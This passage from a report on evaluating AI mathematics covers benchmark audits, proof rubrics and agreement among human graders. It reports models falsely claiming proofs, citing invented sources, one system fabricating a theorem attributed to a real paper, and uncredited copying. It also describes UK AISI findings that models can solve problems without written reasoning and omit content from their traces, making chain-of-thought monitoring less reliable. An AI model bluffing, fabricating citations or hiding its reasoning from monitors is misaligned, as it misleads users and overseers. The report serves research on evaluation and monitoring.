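The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, acknowledge that they didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution. In their own audit, students from leading US universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions, and experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was 18% when several reviewers discussed each case and 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as faulty. The organisers argue that this difference in counting explains much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an essential fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed. The organisers add that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a search of published papers may not confirm.

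In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided which questions were sound. If a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts settled the final version.

| Audit | Questions examined | Result |
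|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% of answers contradicted by published research |
| The organisers | 200 from all subjects | 15.4% expert disagreement |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 in physics, all ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed | 86 faulty |

These percentages measure different things. The 1,143 revised questions are 46% of the benchmark, but some had a fault only in the worked explanation, which no grader uses, and others had only notation errors. The 86 faulty physics questions are 88% of those examined but 43% of the 202 in the test. The true share of faulty questions in the test may be higher than 43%, since nobody examined the other 104.

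Zhai and colleagues kept the revised questions in the test, so they could compare scores on the same questions before and after correction, which was not possible in the physics audit. On text questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33% to 43%, and most other models gained between 7 and 10 points. These gains may be slightly overstated because the models' own answers served as evidence during the revision. The experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced them, the new reference answers will agree with the models a little too often.

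Some revisions also depend on what the question was meant to test. In one computer science question, a small, fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. An engineer tests the setup by using the same model for both roles, and the test-taker must give the expected acceptance rate. The original answer was slightly below 1, because different calculation routines round numbers differently. The revised answer of exactly 1 is correct in theory, but the original may well be right on real hardware, where rounding differences can also cause identical requests to get different replies.

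As with MathArena's Apex set, screening for difficulty probably let through many of the faulty questions. The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and only about 13,000 passed the screening by models and went to human reviewers. If 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong reference answer that the models never gave, those 3,500 questions would have made up 27% of the 13,000.

Faulty questions are also common in much easier benchmarks that nobody screened in this way. Vendrow and colleagues took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong. Faulty questions caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K. One GSM8K question begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". But faulty questions caused only 5% of the errors on a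 set of high-school mathematics questions, so it isn't safe to assume that they explain a model's remaining errors on an old benchmark.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their counts are minimums, because a faulty question goes undetected if every model gives the recorded answer. To find such questions, experts also have to check a random sample of the answers the grader accepted.

Benchmark users have begun to replace the original question sets. In September 2026 the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition of the exam they had spent a year cleaning up. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE and CritPt as legacy tests. Its main index uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond and 40 hard problems from a second version of CritPt. Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, even where the names are almost the same.

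### MathArena's change of grader

MathArena first graded ArXivMath answers with a program based on SymPy, a free computer algebra system. The program accepted equivalent formulas, and the team had reviewed it carefully. But Dekoninck and colleagues report that it failed more often and needed more human intervention as the problems got harder. In August 2026, MathArena replaced it with a language model that compares the final answer with the reference answer.

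They tested the new grader on replies from all the earlier editions, and it judged 99.65% of them correctly, an error rate of about one in 286. If a model makes four attempts at each of the 57 questions in the August edition, the grader would make about one mistake in 228 verdicts, which would change the model's score by less than half a percentage point. Comparing two short answers is much easier than judging a whole proof, so this result is little evidence of how well a language model would judge proofs.

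The 99.65% figure is an average over earlier editions, and the answers to newer, harder questions may be more difficult to compare. It also doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances, or show whether the errors affect some models more than others. The test can't reveal a wrong reference answer, because the grader only checks whether the model's answer matches the reference. ArXivMath still depends on the person who spends a day reviewing each new edition to catch those mistakes.

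## Grading the reasoning by hand

An expert has to read the argument behind a final answer to judge that argument. Evaluators of AI proofs have borrowed their procedures from mathematics competitions and research journals.

### Writing the rubric

Graders need at least one verified solution before they can write a rubric. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a two-day contest of six proof problems for top high-school students, publishes no standard solutions or marking schemes. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions to the 2025 problems from sources such as online mathematics forums, checked them, and divided each problem's seven points among the steps of a proof.

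Problem 1, for example, is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. For instance, the digits of 11³ = 1,331 in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11, because 2 × 22² + 16 × 22 + 11 = 1,331. The rubric has four parts.

| Step | Points | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 | For digit i, counting from 0 on the right, divide n^k by (2n)^i, round down, and take the remainder on division by 2n. |
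| Swap the rounding and the remainder | 3 | The same digit comes from taking the remainder of n^k on division by (2n)^(i+1), dividing it by (2n)^i and rounding down. |
| Find a lower bound | 2 | That remainder is a multiple of n^(i+1), and it isn't zero because n is odd. The digit is therefore at least n/2^i, rounded down. |
| Finish | 1 | Since n^k has at most k digits, every digit is at least n/2^(k−1), rounded down. This is greater than d when n is large enough. |

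The swap earns the most points because it turns an awkward expression into one that is easy to bound. A solution that gets everything else right but doesn't prove that n^k has at most k digits loses the last point and scores 6.

Points should depend on a step's difficulty, not its length. In First Proof's second round, the referees often found that AI solutions covered the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the only justification some solutions gave for a key claim was that it followed from "standard arguments". If a proof has six routine steps and one hard one, a rubric with one point per step would give 6 out of 7 to a solution that skips the hard step. *RefGrader* (2025) tests ways for a language model to write rubrics, and compares giving points for milestones in a proof with weighting steps by how hard the key insight is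 to find.

A rubric also has to allow for proofs its writers didn't think of. The marking schemes in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) list checkpoints that earn points, items that earn nothing, and deductions. Graders are instructed to use the scheme as guidance and accept any sound route. On the USAMO geometry problem, 9 of the models' 44 solutions were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations without any geometric insight. A rubric that gave points only for the usual geometric steps would have failed them.

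### Marking the solutions

Petrov and colleagues used four graders, all of whom had been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of selection for it. The graders first practised on three problems from USAMO 2024, which let them clear up small misunderstandings about the procedure. Each then marked three of the 2025 problems, so two graders independently marked each solution. They recorded a reason for each partial mark and the first point where the reasoning was wrong or lacked an adequate explanation.

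Adding up the points for each step can overrate a flawed proof, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Suppose a solution to Problem 1 gets the swap wrong and then derives a bound from the wrong formula with perfect algebra. A grader who judged each step separately might give 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 points. But the bound applies to the wrong quantity, so the last two steps prove nothing about the digits, and a careful grader would give 1. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also recommends reducing the credit for later steps when an early step has a fatal flaw. In several of its examples, the wrong proofs look much like the right one, so graders can't safely award points just because an expected step appears.

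Some evaluations don't give partial credit. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked each proof as correct or incorrect, with a written justification. They could also flag a judgement as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. A yes-or-no mark is enough to show whether a theorem has been proved, but it gives less information about weak models, since a proof with one repairable gap gets the same mark as nonsense.

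Averaging partial marks hides differences between attempts, just as averaging repeated attempts at a benchmark question does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.5 out of 7 over four attempts at the USAMO geometry problem, which could mean two perfect proofs and two that earned no marks, or four that each earned half marks.

First Proof's second round graded AI solutions by how much work was needed to repair the proof. Thirty mathematicians refereed 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass. Some referees asked the editors where one category ended and the next began. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten.

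The referees also commented on novelty, exposition and citations, which a mark for correctness doesn't cover. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions copied phrasing and even labels from that paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say the same solution from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism.

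### The USAMO 2025 results

Petrov and colleagues published their study in March 2025 and later extended it, but its results are now out of date. A year later, the best models scored near full marks on USAMO 2026, and Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired that contest from MathArena's active tests. The 2025 study is still useful because it shows in detail what proof grading can find that answer checking can't.

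Eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times, producing 264 solutions. The models were asked for a thorough proof and warned that human judges would deduct marks for skipped steps. Each problem was worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

| Model | Average total out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
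| The other seven models | 0.9 (o3-mini) to 2.0 |

The top score of 12.6 is 30% of the maximum, but 12.3 of those points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. DeepSeek released this version two months after the contest, so the problems could have been in its training data. According to Petrov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model available before the problems became public that scored above 5%. The team added the top four models later, and the graders marked them without full anonymity. Only one of the 168 solutions from the other seven models earned full marks.

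The records of first errors help to explain the low marks. Petrov and colleagues sorted these errors into four classes.

| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A fallacy or an unjustified leap | Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them. |
| Assumption | An unproven or false assumption | In the geometry problem, o3-mini assumed that a point was outside a circle, which was false. |
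| Creativity | A fundamentally wrong strategy | In a problem about a game, o3-mini argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. |
| Algebra or arithmetic | A critical miscalculation | DeepSeek-R1 calculated a sum as 1,894,391 when it should have been 3,395,016. |

Flawed logic was the most common first error. The models were generally good at calculation, the skill that short-answer contests reward most directly, but one arithmetic mistake can still ruin a solution. In one solution, DeepSeek-R1 had to check whether a sum was divisible by 8. It is, but the model added incorrectly and got a number that isn't, so it ruled out a case it should have kept.

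Each solution is classed by its first error, which may not be its worst. If a proof has a small gap in an early explanation and a fatal unjustified step later, it is classed by the gap. "Creativity" is also partly a judgment about the model, because the grader sees a wrong strategy and infers that the model couldn't find a better one.

### The right numbers and the wrong box

One solution from QwQ, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, would have been hard to grade with a program that checks only final answers. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k such that the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), ..., C(n, n) is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n.

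The odd values of k are easy to rule out. For n = 2 the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 2^k + 2, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n.

QwQ correctly found that the solution was all even numbers. It then treated the problem as requiring a single boxed answer and boxed only 2. In the same passage, it wrote that, "strictly speaking", the answer was all even positive integers. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a model for a clearly marked final answer, which can teach it to box one even when the problem doesn't call for it.

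A program that checks only the boxed answer would reject this solution, although the correct answer is in the text just above the box. If QwQ had boxed "all even numbers", the program would have given the same reasoning full marks. The human graders gave QwQ an average of 0.0 out of 7 on this problem, so finding the right set of numbers earned it nothing without a proof.

### Claims of success

People who fail an Olympiad problem usually know it, but the models in the 2025 study almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2, in which it wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The graders therefore couldn't rely on a model's claims about its own success to decide which solutions to read closely.

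Some models also supported bad proofs with invented sources. All four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders couldn't find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. First Proof's referees later found real papers cited for results they didn't contain. These errors are harder to spot because the grader has to read the cited paper.

The best current models are much more candid. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. In the August 2026 edition of this test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed a proof. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't prove the statement. It also presented all 13 of its wrong answers on that month's ArXivMath questions as guesses. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, still sometimes claims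 to have proved false statements.

The marking scale can discourage bluffing too. On a scale from 0 to 7, a model loses nothing by submitting a doubtful proof. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system called Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got zero for each. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

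ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra passed seven and Siege passed three. A pass required an average score of at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, notes that this threshold allows minor, easily corrected errors, so ProofCouncil's nine passing proofs may not all be flawless. The survey also warns against combining these results with the second round's, because the problems and the scoring had changed.

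### Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini's working

In 2025 Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to examine 29 reasoning traces that o3-mini produced at high reasoning effort while working on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI supplied the full, unedited traces, which outsiders can't usually see.

| What the mathematicians found | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 13 of 29 |
| A rating of at least 3 out of 5 for using relevant known results | About 66% of traces |
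| Hallucinations, such as misremembered terms and formulas | About 75% of traces |
| Reasoning that came very close to a correct solution | About 18% of the traces with wrong answers |

The mathematicians agreed that the model knew a lot of mathematics. It could often find the right theorem even when the question's author had disguised which one was needed. But it worked informally, and one reviewer called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". It tried quick experiments, noticed patterns and often went no further.

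In one case o3-mini made a correct conjecture and, without trying to prove it, used it to get the right answer. Epoch AI calls it "cheesing" when a model reaches an answer without all the reasoning the problem was meant to require. This happened in a substantial minority of the 13 correct solutions.

Final-answer scoring can't detect cheesing, because a model gets the same number whether it proves a conjecture or assumes it. For example, it can calculate the sum of the first 100 odd numbers correctly without proving the formula it uses. FrontierMath aims for answers that are impossible to guess, which prevents blind guessing, but a model can still find a formula that fits a few small cases and use it to calculate a large, unguessable number.

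The effect on a score can be large. Of the 29 traces, 13 (45%) ended in a correct answer. More than half of those 13, so at least seven (24% of all traces), had no cheesing. If only those solutions had counted, the score would have been between 24% and 45%. But rejecting all the others might be unfair, because a shortcut that the problem's author didn't intend can still be valid mathematics. A reviewer has to decide whether the model left out a necessary step or found a way to avoid it.

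Reading the traces also revealed good work behind wrong answers. On a problem about partitions, the author said the model would have been right if it had summed a series of values it could already calculate. An answer checker scores this attempt zero, the same as one that made no progress.

These percentages don't describe o3-mini's performance on FrontierMath as a whole, because OpenAI ran the test with its own harness on a subset of the problems and Epoch AI didn't have all of the traces. The sample's 45% success rate is well above both published scores for the model (32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI), so successes are probably overrepresented. The descriptions of individual traces are more useful than the percentages, since one clear case is enough to show that a model can answer a FrontierMath problem correctly without a proof.

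The review is also out of date as a description of frontier models. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest level. That score, like o3-mini's, counts only correct final answers.

### Judging a proof and judging a thought process

Petrov and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before grading, so their graders marked only the finished solutions, whereas Epoch AI's reviewers read the traces.

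If every step of a proof follows, the theorem is true, whether the model discovered the proof, remembered it or wrote it after guessing the answer. A grader needs only the text and any works it cites to check it. To judge the model's thought process, however, a grader must find out how the model reached its answer, and the trace may not show this faithfully. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem but did not make it a priority in its review.

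| What the trace contains | What a grader can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A false formula | The written reasoning has an error | Whether the error influenced the answer |
| A pattern from small cases, then the right answer | The trace doesn't prove the answer | Whether the model had better grounds that it didn't write down |
| A complete, valid argument | The answer is correct and the argument proves it | Whether the model found the answer this way |

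Safety researchers face the same uncertainty when they read traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as promising but imperfect, and warns that it might be fragile because developers' choices could make the traces less informative.

More recent evidence suggests that this is happening. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

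In a test especially relevant to grading, the institute's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. They rated difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while no model they had tested earlier got past about 6 minutes.

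The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but they had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This experiment shows that models can omit content when told to, but it doesn't show how often they omit content in ordinary use.

These results don't affect the grading of proofs, but they weaken one argument for trusting traces. If a model can't solve a problem without writing anything down, its written working must contribute something to the answer, even if not every line matters. That argument applied to problems above roughly the 6-minute level for the earlier models, but it applies only above roughly the 40-minute level for GPT-6 Astra. The model may be able to solve easier problems without the trace, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about its method should also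 test it on similar problems with no written working allowed.

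## Bias and disagreement among human graders

Two experts using the same rubric can give the same proof different marks. Some of the difference is random inconsistency and some is bias, and comparing the graders' marks can help distinguish the two.

Suppose grader A gives five proofs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points out of 7, and grader B gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never agree, but B is always one point harsher, so adding a point to each of B's marks would remove the difference. Grader C gives the same proofs 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6. C's average is the same as A's, so no fixed correction would make their marks match, but averaging the two sets of marks would cancel some of the random errors.

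Comparing grader A's marks with grader B's shows that B is harsher, but not which of them is right. If both gave an extra point to any proof that resembled the textbook's, they could agree on every mark and both be biased.

Graders may also disagree because they are following different standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) prints two marking policies that differ on solutions that state a difficult claim and sketch a sensible way to prove it, but leave out the proof. The policy for olympiad solutions treats the omission as a substantial error, while the one for expert-level mathematics treats it as minor unless someone has found a reason why the sketched route fails. Two careful graders using different policies would disagree about every proof with such a gap.

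### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of solutions to which two graders give identical marks. On a scale with many points, evaluators often also report the share of marks that are no more than one point apart. Both figures can be high just because nearly all the solutions are bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out their own total of passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

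In this invented example, two graders mark 100 proofs, most of them wrong.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A fails | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The graders agree on 90 of the 100 proofs. But each fails 93% of them, so by chance they would both fail a proof 86.5% of the time (0.93²) and both pass one 0.5% of the time (0.07²). The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.870, and kappa is only (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23. Both graders passed only 2 of the 12 proofs that at least one of them passed.

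If the same graders had both passed 45 proofs, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, they would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.80. Because kappa depends on the mix of good and bad solutions, values from different sets of solutions aren't directly comparable.

Ordinary kappa also treats marks of 6 and 7 as just as much of a disagreement as marks of 0 and 7. Quadratic weighted kappa gives larger differences more weight:

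κ_w = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ]

Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions to which the first grader gives i points and the second gives j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. A seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

### Two experts on the same flawed proofs

In October 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* reported how closely human experts agreed when grading flawed solutions to USAMO 2025 problems. The team inserted errors into correct solutions, with each error meant to lose particular points on the rubric. Two annotators then graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Pairs of experts also graded 50 flawed solutions that a language model had produced in a similar way.

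| Agreement between two experts | 48 solutions with errors inserted by people | 50 solutions with errors inserted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical marks | 58% | 51% |
| Within one point | 85% | 100% |
| Within two points | 94% | 100% |
| Average difference | 0.62 points | 0.49 points |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The experts gave identical marks less often in the second set, but they were never more than one point apart, so the weighted kappa is slightly higher. In the first set, about three of the 48 solutions got marks at least three points apart, which is nearly half the scale. A single grader's mark is therefore a fairly good guide to the quality of most solutions, but can be badly wrong for a particular one.

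The annotators' average marks for the first set differed by 0.08 points, so neither was noticeably harsher overall. Nearly all their disagreement was about individual solutions, which is the kind of disagreement that averaging reduces. They also had an easier job than many graders because the errors matched the rubric. They might agree less about a proof that uses an approach the rubric's writers hadn't considered.

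The same paper cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% for contest proofs marked simply right or wrong. That rate would give a kappa of 0.81 if both graders passed half the proofs, but only 0.47 if both passed a tenth.

### How First Proof's referees decided

First Proof's second round, in June 2026, is useful for studying disagreement because the organisers published the referees' reports on all 39 AI solutions and the final decisions.

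Abouzaid and colleagues recruited three specialists for each problem and assigned two or all three to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. They replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which was which. The specialists met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, but the organisers told them to make their own judgements.

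The line between minor and major revisions mattered most, because it separated a pass from a fail. When referees were unsure about an error or gap, the editors asked them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had corrected it. The solution needed only minor revisions if they would trust the correction without checking it, and major revisions otherwise. For example, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair one solution to Problem 10, and the editors classified that solution as needing major revisions.

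The editors' decisions were as follows.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The editors' written summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 of these and split on two. Treating each of the 24 as a pair of verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.87, so the referees didn't agree just because so many solutions were hopeless. For the other 15, the summaries describe the comments without listing every verdict, so the overall rate of disagreement could be higher. The referees also worked in the same place and could discuss the mathematics, which probably brought their verdicts closer together.

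Both disagreements were about ProofCouncil's solutions. On Problem 1, one referee called the solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, mainly because some statements were hard to understand. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that ProofCouncil had wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. In both cases the editors chose the lower category, which didn't change whether the solution passed.

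The passing standard affected the results more than either of these splits. The editors ruled that a correct, comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Three solutions to Problem 2 therefore passed even though they closely followed an existing paper without proper credit. If the editors had rejected them for that, as a journal probably would, the number of passing solutions would have fallen from 17 to 14, and the number of problems solved from seven to six.

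ProofCouncil's total also depends on how to count a technical failure. It produced nothing for Problem 6 because its requests to OpenAI's service kept failing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem with a solution from a separate retry. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own account, compares the two systems on the other nine problems, where ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT passed four. On all ten, the score is six to five. The editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 too, for a total of seven.

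### Hiding the author

Knowing who wrote something can change what people think of it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which 556 people showed a 13.7-percentage-point preference for literary passages labelled as human-written. The effect on proof grading may be much smaller, because marking a proof against a rubric leaves less room for taste than choosing between two pieces of prose. It could still matter for borderline proofs.

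Blinding hides which system wrote a solution, but graders who know that every solution came from an AI may still be harsh or generous to all of them. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes "us vs them" feelings towards AI companies among the mathematicians who prepared the second round. If referees felt the same way and marked every system down equally, the ranking would stay the same, but too few problems would be counted as solved.

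One way to test for this is to mix human proofs in with the AI ones. First Proof had an expert check each human solution before the test, but in a separate round, so there was no blind comparison. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave research proposals by people and by AI almost identical average ratings, 3.52 and 3.51. This doesn't rule out a bias, because the AI proposals could have been better and the reviewers could have marked them down.

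Blinding can also fail because graders recognise the style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* relied on. Proofs from two AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as an AI proof was to a human one, and this held across different models. An experienced grader might therefore recognise an unlabelled AI proof, even if someone had rewritten its sentences. The study is weaker evidence that graders could tell one AI model from another, because the models' proofs resembled each other.

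First Proof's referees needed only to distinguish between AI systems, and some solutions had distinctive features. One referee complained that Momus's phrase "structurally mandates" sounded unnatural, and referees of another Momus solution noticed odd uses of "exactly" and "strictly". Momus ran on Google's Gemini, while the other three systems relied mainly or entirely on GPT-5.5 Pro, so a referee familiar with both models might have guessed which solution came from Gemini. But each referee saw solutions to only one problem, so they had little chance to learn a system's style.

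Organisers can check how well blinding worked by asking referees to guess which system wrote each solution. With four systems, about 25% of guesses should be right by chance, and a much higher rate would mean that the animal names hadn't hidden the systems' identities well. Blinding can also fall short when language models do the grading. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that most of the models' preference for their own answers remained when the names were hidden.

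### The later models in the USAMO study

The graders in the USAMO 2025 study did not mark five of the models fully blind, because Petrov and colleagues added them after the initial grading. These were the top four models and Grok 3, which averaged only 2.0 points out of 42.

The graders' knowledge of model names is unlikely to explain the top four's lead. Even the weakest of the four scored 6 points above the best anonymous model, and the graders had to justify each partial mark in published notes. Grok 3 also scored low, even though the graders might have known its name. But a bias of a point or two could have changed the order of the top four. Petrov and colleagues could not statistically separate those four models even without allowing for such a bias.

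Graders' standards can also drift between rounds of grading. Each of the four graders marked 132 solutions (11 models, four attempts each, on three problems). If they had become more lenient by the second round, all five later models would have benefited, and averaging the two graders' marks would not have removed the effect. A simple check is to include some first-round solutions in the second round, without telling the graders, and see if the marks change.

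First Proof's referees each read at most four solutions, so they had less reason to tire or let their standards drift. But Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician took hours to decipher them.

### Order, style and favourite methods

A referee who reads several solutions to one problem inevitably compares them. One referee wrote in a report on Problem 1, "As I wrote in my review of another, similar, AI solution", and other referees ranked the solutions by how well they were written. Comparison can help, since a gap is easier to notice after reading a proof that fills it. But a mediocre solution may get a better mark if the referee has just read three very poor ones. Giving each referee the solutions in a different random order turns this possible bias into random variation, which averaging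 can reduce.

Fluent writing can make a weak argument look strong. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI proofs that sound confident but contain a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. First Proof's specialists caught some errors of this kind. They found ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 generally lucid and readable, but rejected it because its most important step was missing. Its solution to Problem 5 cited a theorem as if the result held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions too rare to affect probabilities). The editors noted that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding this error.

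These cases show that experts can see past good prose, but they don't show how often experts fail to. To measure that, an evaluator could write a polished version and a plain version of the same flawed proof and give each version to a different group of graders. Length is a similar problem, because a grader may take thoroughness on routine steps as a sign that the hard steps are sound. First Proof limited each solution to 12 pages, but some systems still proved trivial facts at length.

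Graders may also prefer the method they would have used themselves, a particular risk when the person who set the problem helps to judge it. A referee of one solution to Problem 2 complained that it cited other papers and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not". This suggests that the referee wrote the uncited paper, whose author had also set the problem. Such a person understands the method better than anyone, but may care more than others about who gets credit for it. The complaint could not keep the solution from passing, because the rules did not allow a correct proof to fail for bad citations.

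The decisions on other problems suggest that referees accepted unfamiliar methods. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 used a different approach from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. Three solutions to Problem 9 passed with combinatorial interpretations that differed from the human one, although the referees found parts of these solutions contrived or unnatural.

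### Separate marks in the third round

An overall verdict combines several judgements, and reviewers may combine them differently. A study of ordinary peer review presented at the Peer Review Congress found many inconsistencies in how reviewers turned ratings on individual criteria into an overall recommendation. Two reviewers can agree that a proof is correct but badly written and still disagree about whether to accept it.

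For its third round, in October 2026, First Proof asked 30 experts to mark correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to its press release (First Proof, 2026), ProofCouncil passed nine problems on correctness for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven for $36. The academic harness MerLean passed four, and Humanize, which used the open model Kimi K3, passed none.

Separate marks for citations and exposition revealed weaknesses that the correctness scores did not reflect. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. *From Solvers to Research* reports that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average mark for exposition, although four got full marks. A mathematician who hopes to publish a proof needs all three marks, though the correctness mark is enough to find out whether the theorem is true.

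The new marks for correctness also distinguished two kinds of failure that had received the same verdict in June. On Problem 4 in the second round, ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly stated that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT invented a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed it to a real paper and deduced the answer from it. The editors rejected both, but under the October rules an admitted partial result scored zero and a wrong solution could score below zero.

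Referees could still disagree about a solution, and the average of their marks decided whether it passed. With a threshold of 0.5, marks of 1 and 0 from two referees would be just enough. Marks of 1, 1 and −1 from three referees would average 0.33, so the solution would fail even though two of them considered it fully correct. One harsh referee could therefore change the result for a problem, and each problem is worth a tenth of the score.

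According to the press release, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. ProofCouncil's June score was six under the published decisions, so the claim is true for ProofCouncil only if the score also counts the problem it never submitted, which makes it seven.

### Company money and outside work

AI companies helped to pay for tests of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave First Proof unrestricted donations, and by the third round Google.org was also a supporter. In the second round, the organisers used company donations to help pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but not to pay the editors or directors. OpenAI's model was one of the four systems tested in that round. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the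 third round.

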